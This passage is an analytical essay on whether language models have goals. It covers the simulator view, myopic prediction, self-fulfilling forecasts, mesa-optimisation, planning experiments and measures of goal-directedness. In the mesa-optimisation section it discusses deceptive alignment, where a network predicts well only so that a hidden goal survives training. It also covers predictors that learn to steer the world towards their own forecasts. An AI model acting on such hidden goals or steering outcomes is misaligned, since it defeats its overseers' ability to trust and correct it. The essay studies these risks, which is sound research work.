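Janus calls GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning insofar as the network learned to do what its training rewarded. This is a substantial assumption, because different rules can fit the same training text but give different predictions for new text. Two networks could make identical predictions for all text dated before 2030. For text with a later date, one could continue to predict as accurately as it can, while the other favours words that might persuade readers to donate to a certain charity. A test on older text could not distinguish them, yet the second network is not just a simulator and arguably has a goal.

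One defender of the essay replies that this worry misdescribes training. Gradient descent fits a curve to data by adjusting a function to make its outputs less inaccurate. It doesn't give the network a goal that the network might get wrong. That is a good reason to think the charity network is unlikely, since nothing in ordinary text would push the weights towards it. But this is an argument about how training works, and the simulator view assumes its conclusion. A more cautious commenter preferred to say that GPT currently produces simulations, not that it is a simulator.

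### What "simulation" means

Some critics find the word "simulator" too loose to be useful. Saying that a model gave an answer because it was simulating someone who would say that explains very little. And if any program that generates one state after another is a simulator, then so is AlphaZero when it looks ahead in a game.

One reply is that AlphaZero cannot take on different characters. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, it will look for strong moves, while a good predictor of chess records would try to continue as Carlsen would. The simulator view also supplies a rule of thumb that a base model will continue a text the way the process that most likely wrote it would. The rule sometimes fails. For example, a mathematician's text might go on to list the factors of a number too large for the model to factor. But the rule makes predictions that can turn out false, so the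 view is more than an empty metaphor.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, tries to make the idea exact by using causal abstraction, a mathematical account of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed system. An observer has a causal model of something, such as a coin toss, and a rule for reading the language model's outputs as states of that thing. The language model simulates the coin for this observer if

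M_O(Pr_O) = τ(M_L(Pr_L))

The left side is the distribution of heads and tails that the observer's causal model, M_O, gives for the starting conditions the observer expects, Pr_O. The right side is the distribution the observer gets by prompting the language model, M_L, and translating its outputs with the rule τ. Pr_L covers the observer's choice of prompt and the random numbers used in sampling. If the two sides are close but not equal, the simulation is approximate.

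For an observer who expects a fair coin, the definition gives these results:

| Model's probabilities | How the loop picks a token | Outputs the observer accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Always the likelier | "Heads", "Tails" | Fails, with heads every time |
| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | At random, by probability | "Heads", "Tails" | Very nearly succeeds |
| "Heads" 0.9, "Tails" 0.1 | At random, by probability | "Heads", "Tails" | Fails |
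| "H" 0.5, "T" 0.5 | At random, by probability | "Heads", "Tails" | Fails |
| "H" 0.5, "T" 0.5 | At random, by probability | "Heads", "Tails", "H", "T" | Succeeds |

The first two rows describe the same network, so whether there is a simulation depends partly on the loop. This supports Shanahan and colleagues, who count the sampling procedure as part of the simulator. Janus usually applies the word "simulator" to the network alone. The last two rows differ only in the observer, so one person can see a simulated coin and another a failure.

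The definition answers the charge of looseness in principle, because it specifies what would count as failing to simulate. But Simmons aims to illustrate the definition rather than argue for it, and the example leaves out interventions, such as someone placing the coin heads up. Without interventions, the test only compares two sets of frequencies. They would matter much more for a simulated agent. To show that a model simulates Ana, an observer would have to check that her offers change in the right way when the hull cracks or a court fixes the price. Even then, the observer would learn only how Ana appears to them, not how the network produces her.

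### Premise 3 for base models

The simulator view blocks one objection to premise 3. The goals of the characters a base model writes don't prove that the model itself has goals. If they did, the model that wrote Ana and Ben would want both a high price and a low one, and would lose both desires when the story ended.

The simulator view gives good reason to think that a base model has no goal about what its text says, provided the network learned roughly what its training rewarded. It does not show that premise 3 is true, and it leaves open whether the model has the goal of predicting accurately, which is the exception Chalmers made when he wrote "beyond completing text".

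The simulator view also creates a difficulty for critics of goal-based definitions, who need base models to be intelligent and to lack goals. Janus holds that a model has to simulate something to do anything intelligent. If the intelligence belongs to the simulacra, it often belongs to characters that do pursue goals, at least in the sense of agency as interpretation, and a defender of goal-based definitions can accept that. The critics' best answer comes from Yudkowsky, although he rejects the word "simulator". A model that can predict the factors of 8633, or exactly which mistake someone is about to make, has an ability that the people it writes about may lack, so that ability belongs to the model whether or not its characters have goals.

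## Whether learning to predict gives a model a goal

A common reply to premise 3 is that a next-token predictor does have a goal, which is to predict well. The simulator view leaves this possibility open. But "it aims to predict well" could describe very different systems, so it helps to separate three hypotheses about a base model:

- No goal: training has produced a rule that turns text into good probabilities, and nothing in the network represents accuracy or selects outputs for it.
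- Present-token goal: the network selects each output because it expects that output to be accurate, and gives no weight to later outputs.
- Long-run goal: the network selects outputs so that its predictions will be accurate over time. It would accept a worse prediction now if that made later text easier to predict, and it would favour influencing the world for the same reason.

A goal of predicting only the current token would make premise 3 false, but it would hardly matter for AI risk, because resources and survival wouldn't help the model predict that token. Both could help it achieve a long-run goal.

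### What fixed text rewards

In pre-training, a model's outputs never change the text that determines its score. Suppose the text is a weather diary. Half of the entries begin with "Rain again". The other half begin with "Sun" followed by one of four words, each equally often. Entries that begin with "Rain" are easier to predict, so a model with a long-run goal would prefer more of them. The table gives the average log loss over the first two words of an entry, assuming the model has perfectly learned what follows each first word.

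| Probability given to "Rain" | Loss on the fixed diary | Loss on a diary the model writes itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0 |

With the fixed diary, giving "Rain" too high a probability raises the average loss on the first word and does not change how hard the second word is to predict. It would lower the total loss only if the model's own words replaced the diary's. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, calls training "consequence-blind" when, as here, the data do not depend on what the model does.

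The post also argues that pre-training rewards more than accuracy on the present token. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, the calculations at one token can use intermediate results from earlier tokens, so training also adjusts the earlier calculations to be useful later. For example, the next word after "The Eiffel Tower" is very likely to be "is", but researchers have found that models retrieve facts about the tower, such as its location, at this point.

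To test what happens without this preparation, researchers ran informal experiments with four ordinary transformers and four in which training could not adjust earlier calculations to help predict later tokens. The restriction reduced performance slightly in models with 117 million weights and more in larger ones, up to 1.5 billion. Their post gives no figures for this effect, and they warn against treating the result as strong evidence.

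Pre-training rewards accuracy across a whole text, but a model cannot change the text, so it can improve its accuracy only by preparing to predict the text. A student could do better in an exam by revising or by persuading the examiner to set easier questions, but pre-training rewards only the equivalent of revising.

This does not show that a base model lacks a long-run goal. If a network had such a goal and its outputs could not affect the diary, it would still do best by giving "Rain" a probability of 0.5. A low loss on fixed text is therefore equally consistent with all three hypotheses. The main reason to doubt the long-run goal is that calculations about how to influence text would never lower the loss, so gradient descent would produce them only as a by-product of something else.

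### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Once people act on a model's predictions, the model can predict more accurately by influencing what happens. The AI researcher Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) prompted a debate about whether a machine built only to predict would make self-fulfilling prophecies. To see why it might, suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast p that a town will run out of petrol this week. Drivers who read a high forecast fill their tanks, so the probability of a shortage is 0.05 + 0.9p.

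The only accurate forecast is 0.5, because 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5. Its expected log score, the negative of the expected log loss, is −0.693. A forecast of 0.9 makes the probability 0.86, so it is slightly wrong, but its expected score is

0.86 × log 0.9 + 0.14 × log 0.1 = −0.413

which is much better. Other forecasts compare as follows:

| Published forecast | Probability of a shortage | Expected log score |
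|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.413 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | −0.628 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | −0.413 |
| 0.987 | 0.938 | −0.280 |

Every other forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 scores better than the accurate one. Scores are better when the town is more predictable, whether shortages are likely or unlikely, so 0.1 scores as well as 0.9.

The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasts that do affect outcomes. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is accurate once people have reacted to it. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome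 a probability of 0 or 1.

A different scoring rule can make the forecast that scores best as accurate as one likes if there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence. But the rule must penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than errors at others. No proper scoring rule can guarantee this degree of accuracy with three or more outcomes, as when a language model chooses among thousands of tokens.

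These results are about forecasts that maximise the score, and training need not produce such forecasts. Let q be the probability of a shortage. As p rises, the expected score changes at the rate

(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) + 0.9 · log(p / (1 − p))

The term before the plus sign, the accuracy term, is the gain in accuracy if q stays fixed. The term after it, the influence term, is the gain from changing q. At p = 0.9 the accuracy term is −0.44 and the influence term is +1.98, so an algorithm that used both would push the forecast up towards 0.987. But a forecast cannot change a record of past weeks, so training on that record uses only the accuracy term and pushes the forecast down.

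If the newspaper publishes 0.9 for long enough, shortages happen in 86% of weeks, and a model that learns from those weeks will forecast 0.86. Publishing 0.86 in turn leads to a forecast of 0.824. After 20 rounds of retraining the forecast is about 0.55, and it keeps moving towards 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to fixed points in this way under suitable conditions.

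A forecast can still have a large influence at a fixed point. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would be accurate once readers react to it. Under their formula, repeated retraining ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. Whether the bank suffers a run may then depend on the initial forecast, although nothing selected the forecast for its effect on the bank.

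Replying to Demski, John Maxwell (2019) doubted in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. It might model the world as containing a machine that makes accurate predictions, without identifying that machine as itself. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, adds that such prophecies may not require self-knowledge, since they could also come from a belief that some "superpredictors" are very accurate. In either case, a self-fulfilling prophecy alone does not show that a predictor has a long-run goal.

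### When model output becomes training data

A base model's text can affect the world too, and some of the results may end up in the training data of later models. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that this could turn predictors into agents. It starts from active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things constantly reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. An animal that expects to be warm but feels cold can reduce this difference by revising its expectation or by acting, for example by moving into the sun.

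Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model's training text to an animal's senses and its outputs to an animal's actions. Those outputs reach the world when people publish them, follow a plan the model wrote, feed them into other software or learn an idea from them. What was mostly missing in 2023 was a way for the model to perceive the results, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to close this loop, from loosest to tightest:

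1. Model output gets onto the web and into the training data of the next model.
2. Developers train later versions on users' conversations with earlier ones.
3. A model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

Some researchers predict that as the feedback loop between models' actions and what they observe tightens, models will learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tries to make them more agentic.

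A model's outputs can indeed affect later models in its lineage. Suppose a model explains tides with an unusual comparison, and students copy it onto their websites. The next model learns the comparison from those pages and repeats it to more students. Text on the web now matches the models' predictions more closely, and the comparisons that people like to copy will spread furthest.

But a model can be trained on an earlier model's output without being trained to make its own output easier to predict. Suppose a model writes a weather diary, starting each entry with "Rain" with a probability of 0.9, and a developer trains the next model on it. About 90% of the entries begin with "Rain", so the next model will learn to give "Rain" a probability of about 0.9. If that model writes the next diary, chance may move the figure up or down, but ordinary training does not push it towards 1, where the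 loss on that word would be zero. This is because the text is fixed during each training run, even if an earlier model wrote all of it.

Active inference describes systems that already select actions to reduce their prediction errors. A network's outputs can affect its later inputs, but something else has to make the network select outputs for that effect. When the outputs return as web text used to train a later model, the network would also have to value the accuracy of a successor with different weights. Kulveit and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they require successive models to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another.

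Developers could accidentally supply the missing selection for influence. Suppose a company tries different petrol forecasters in different towns over many rounds, each time keeping the one with the best score. A forecaster that always announces 0.9 will tend to beat one that always announces 0.5, even if neither has any representation of drivers.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that forbids this. The predictor's training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing may reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Developers may not choose between saved versions by comparing their errors after release. They may record later events only as data for a new training run. When several forecasts would be accurate, as with the bank run, separate code chooses between them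 by written criteria that people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes making that choice by searching for a single canonical answer.

Training on web text that happens to include model output can meet the condition about selection, so the active inference argument applies only weakly. The argument applies much better to continuous learning that credits a model for the later results of its outputs, and to companies that keep whichever version performs best after release. Web text also raises a problem that *How LLMs are and are not myopic* leaves open. If a model recognises that a text comes from a model like itself, predicting the next word partly means predicting its own output, and many different predictions could then be accurate.

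### A goal as a by-product

Even if training never rewards influence, a network might develop a goal because pursuing one helps it predict. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. For example, designers optimise a bottle cap to hold water in, but the cap itself optimises nothing. In their terms, an optimiser searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights with a low loss. A network trained this way is a mesa-optimiser if it is also an optimiser.

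The network's objective may differ from the one that guided training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two objectives would lead it to different places.

One of their reasons for expecting learned search is that it copes well with variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the range of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and has to prepare for N situations, each of which needs a different policy. Building a search that supplies x bits in whichever situation arises costs f(x) bits, so each situation gets

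(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 bits of optimization power to divide among the situations a network must handle, and building a search that adds 10 bits in every situation uses 500 of them. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 100 bits for each, and one with search gets 60. With 1,000 situations, the network without search gets 1 bit for each, and the one with search gets 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but web text is extremely varied, so this calculation gives some reason to expect search in a good predictor.

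They also argue that training that favours simple networks may favour search, because a short procedure for solving any maze takes less space than a long list of turns. In addition, much text comes from people who pursue goals, and a network that can work out what people would do to reach a goal may be able to use the same machinery itself.

Other considerations suggest that training may not produce a model that searches for ways to reach a goal. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, which favours ready-made rules over long searches. Gradient descent also works by small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

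If a base model does learn to search, it may search for something other than accurate predictions. To continue a chess record, for example, the network might search for moves that help White win, and then, on the next move, for moves that help Black. This would be real goal-directed calculation, but the objective would come from the text and change with it.

It is harder to see why a network would search for accuracy itself. To score a candidate prediction, it would need an estimate of the next token, which it could simply output. A representation of accuracy might still help it decide which problems need more computation. But for most tokens, the hypothesis that the network has no goal explains its low loss with less machinery than the hypothesis that it aims for accuracy, whether on the present token or over the long run.

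A mesa-optimiser could also predict well only as a means to some other goal, for instance because good predictions let that goal survive training. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training would be very unlikely to find a dangerous predictor by accident. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to make many errors that fit together, such as repeatedly understating a particular danger. They prove that, under their assumptions,

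probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but the theorem does not establish this. Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning suggests how C could be large. If training finds simple networks more easily, and networks that pursue goals are often simple, training could produce them more often than other networks with the same loss, even without any reward for harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser hidden in the weights remains a concern, although they think sustained deception would show up as coordinated errors. Unlike ordinary pre-training, their design also separates "someone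 wrote this" from "this is true". They think a model that learns to imitate people, as base models do, may also imitate human drives.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers have looked inside language models for a modest form of goal-seeking, in which a model picks a later word and writes towards it. In the best-known case, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Components associated with "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these components, the model often ended the second line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

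So the network represented a later word, and this representation affected the words leading up to it. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so we can't determine from this result whether learning to predict is enough to produce such plans.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, including base models. To change a planned rhyme, they calculated the difference between the network's average internal activity after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another, then added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, a model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

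Changing the activity at the end of the first line might only alter the model's record of which sound it has to match, and a model without a plan could use that record when it reached the last word. A second test is therefore more informative. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final rhyme, then had each model complete what was left of the second line. In all the models, the new last word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words in the middle of the line already led towards that rhyme. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally rhymed better, but the effect appeared in base models too.

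Other studies found less planning:

- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, required a plan both to cause a later word and to shape the words before it. In the Qwen-3 models they studied, a representation of "accountant" could make a model write "an" instead of "a". The ability grew with size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in couplets.
- Ma and Rui, in *Where’s the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme from the end of the first line in three families of models. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when writing.
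- *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to a small instruction-tuned model, Gemma-2-2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but components for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

In a 2026 conference talk, Raghunathan, in *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, reported simple tasks that require planning far ahead, on which next-token training fails and training on several tokens at once succeeds. Planning is thus something that prediction can teach, but it does so unreliably and, in the rhyming studies, mostly over short distances. (Researchers have also looked for plans in models that navigate mazes and grids.)

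Pre-training can reward this kind of planning even though it never rewards influence, because the people who wrote the text planned. Suppose 60% of the people who begin a certain sentence are about to write "accountant" and 40% "teacher". A good predictor gives "an" a probability of 0.6, which it can do by estimating which noun the writer has in mind. When the same network generates text, its estimate of the noun works as a plan, because the article it writes restricts which noun can follow.

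This is some evidence for agency as mechanism, but not for the long-run goal. A network with that goal would give "an" a probability above 0.6 if the text after "accountant" were easier to predict. The rhyming experiments did not test for such a preference. They found a network preparing for a word that suits the poem, and that aim lasts only until the end of the line.

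## Tests of whether a model pursues a goal

The rhyming experiments found aims that last for a single line of verse. Researchers have also tried to test whether a system pursues a goal throughout a task, and whether a language model has preferences that nobody gave it. They define goal-directedness in different ways, so the same system can score high on one test and low on another.

### Predicting a system by its goal

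In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. It is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse can see that there is cheese on its left or its right, each equally often, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The observer imagines a series of cheese-seeking mice with every possible success rate. Each behaves as randomly as its success rate allows, so the observer assumes nothing else about it. (This is the "maximum entropy" in the measure's full name, maximum entropy goal-directedness.) The score comes from whichever imagined mouse best predicts the real one:

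MEG = max E[log p(choice) − log(1/n)]

Here p(choice) is the probability that the imagined mouse gives to the real mouse's choice, n is the number of options, and E is the average over the real mouse's behaviour. If there are several choices, the total score is the sum of their scores.

The best match is an imagined mouse that also succeeds 80% of the time. Using it to predict the real mouse's choices gives an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the real mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

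An observer who does not know a model's goal can score the model against a family of goals and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with agents on a small grid that had a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the agents' score for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would have reached it by chance. But the score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest squares in the area and so behaved just like agents whose goal was only those squares.

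This is a small example of the problem Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity, which they illustrate with the tennis player. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece or any piece, and it may want it now or later. Its behaviour in one grid fits all of these goals equally well.

Random behaviour is also an easy standard to beat. Orseau and colleagues compared goals with simple mechanical rules, but this measure compares them only with chance. A thermostat that heats the room whenever, and only when, it is cold would get the maximum score for keeping the room warm, even though a mechanical rule predicts its behaviour perfectly. A high score is evidence that the system's success was not due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the system is an agent or a device.

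For a base model, the result depends on the goal tested. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. In pre-training, a base model cannot affect the text, so it scores zero for any goal about what the text says. It can affect its log loss, and a well-trained model would score high for the goal of predicting accurately. But a good weather model would too, so a high score would not show that a base model has that goal.

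A model that generates text can get a high score too easily, because a broad enough set of goals includes the trivial goal of doing exactly what the model does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on its text would not be very informative. The observer has to choose some other outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. An observer who chooses the wrong outcome may miss a strong goal.

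Rajcic and Søgaard describe a grid with no cheese, in which every mouse scores zero for goal-directedness towards cheese. They object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all the mice count as equally goal-directed. This is true but a weak objection, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse pursues cheese.

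Their example with two mice shows a more serious problem. If the mice compete for one piece of cheese and one walks away, it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To work out what a cheese-loving mouse would do, the observer has to know what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Language models often interact with people, so this problem normally arises when testing them.

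### Using the abilities a model has

A system can fail because it lacks ability, even if it is doing all it can to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

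where R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from choosing at random, and R* is the best average score that a system with the same relevant capabilities could get. A system that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

In the Two Coins Game, the player that predicts perfectly but samples its guess from the true odds wins 3/8 of rounds. Guessing at random wins 1/3, and the best use of the same knowledge wins 1/2. Its goal-directedness is therefore

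(3/8 − 1/3) / (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/4

If the player is a language model sampled at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the score to 1/2, and lowering it to 0 raises the score to 1. Like universal intelligence, this score describes the network together with the loop that samples from it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure scores the sampler more harshly, at 0.06 out of a possible 1.10, because guesses that follow the true odds are almost as hard to predict as random ones.

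Nobody knows R* for a real language model, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from simpler tasks. They described a set of three to five blocks to the model in text, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the height. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
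| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower of two |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible |
| Plan and Execute | Build those towers, with a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights |

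For the first task, they also tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block when that was all it had to do. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If random pairs of blocks make towers of 15 cm on average, the simulated builder reaches 17 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm, then the model improves on random by 1.5 cm and the simulated builder by 2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75.

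The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the results do not rule out that they reached it.

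No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they could carry out a given building plan almost perfectly, yet did no better than the others on the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt said its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

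These scores are accurate only if the simple tasks measure what a model can do. If a model also made little effort on the simple tasks, it would seem less capable than it was, and its goal-directedness score would be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible but hard to check.

A low score can also have causes other than weak motivation. The sampler in the Two Coins Game scores 1/4 because of a temperature setting. A chatbot might take few measurements because its developers rewarded short answers, and so could be strongly directed towards a goal that conflicts with the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy while pursuing something else, and say their test covers only the goal they specified.

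### A language model in a maze

Looking inside the network might help to distinguish a model that lacks ability from one that isn't pursuing the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. They gave the model a map made of text symbols and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

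The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal on the most maze-like grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the goal's location, since a habit such as moving right would have failed on the mirrored grids.

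The researchers then added keys to some grids:

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that took the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and a key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

When there was a key but no door, the model made few mistakes, but 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the key has to come first. That explanation also makes the perfect result in the first row less impressive, because the model didn't have to work out for itself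 that it needed the key.

The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to find out what the network represented. One probe reconstructed the map, identifying about 70% of squares correctly and usually placing the goal close to its true position, with an average error of less than two steps even on the largest grids. Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

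The figure is weaker evidence than it seems. With only four possible moves, some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Conversely, of the moves that were wrong on the reconstructed map, 86.6% were right on the real grid for the smallest size and 61.1% for the largest. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did. The simplest explanation is that some of the map's errors arose because the probe read the network's representation of the grid imperfectly.

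A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its internal activity. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. For longer sequences, the activity before the reasoning was more informative, but the probe still got the first five moves all right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get them right about 0.1% of the time, though that is a low baseline because paths often continue in a straight line. The network seems to contain rough plans for the next few moves.

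A probe can find information that the network does not use. To test whether the network used the information, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They copied the network's internal activity from its run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers together always did. But copying every layer is close to giving the network the other grid as input, so it does not show which part of the network directs it to the goal.

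Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a part has to exist. Two systems can seek cheese by completely different internal means, and one system can use different means on different occasions. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This counts against looking for a universal signature of a goal in the weights, but Arghal and colleagues studied the activity of a single network, where the same information is more likely to take the same form each time.

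The probe found the location of the goal square, which the prompt had marked with a "G". A more direct objection is that a network would need to represent that location even if it only had to describe the grid. One could run the same probes while the model described the grid and compare the results to find out what was specific to pursuing the goal.

### Consistent preferences

In the block and maze experiments, the prompt told the model what to achieve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models prefer when the prompt does not tell them. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a devastating asteroid impact, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers:

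P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Each event has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the gap between two events into a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the event with the higher average 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. Their choices were also less likely to form a cycle, such as a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot, and a parrot over a kayak. Choices made by coin toss would form a cycle in one of every four sets of three options, but those of the largest models did so in less than 1% of sets. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much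 the same in seven languages, under different wordings, and in the middle of long software logs.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems have emerged in language models. The utilities they calculated for GPT-4o imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

The model's choices are consistent, but that doesn't show that it pursues anything. A table that gave every event a number would also produce perfectly consistent choices, but it would do nothing to bring the events about. Even in the open-ended questions, the model only had to say what it would do.

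It is also unclear whose preferences these are. When the researchers began the prompt with "You are Joe Biden" or the name of another politician, the model's choices changed to match that politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump only 0.13. One network can therefore produce many utility functions. The one that appears when the prompt names nobody may belong to the assistant character that post-training made the default, as one would expect on the simulator view.

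Some answers depended more on the letter labelling an event than on the event itself. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever event came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the utility function fit better. But the better fit shows only that the habit has little to do with the events, not that it expresses indifference. By the same reasoning, a program that always answered "A" would be indifferent between any two events, however different they were.

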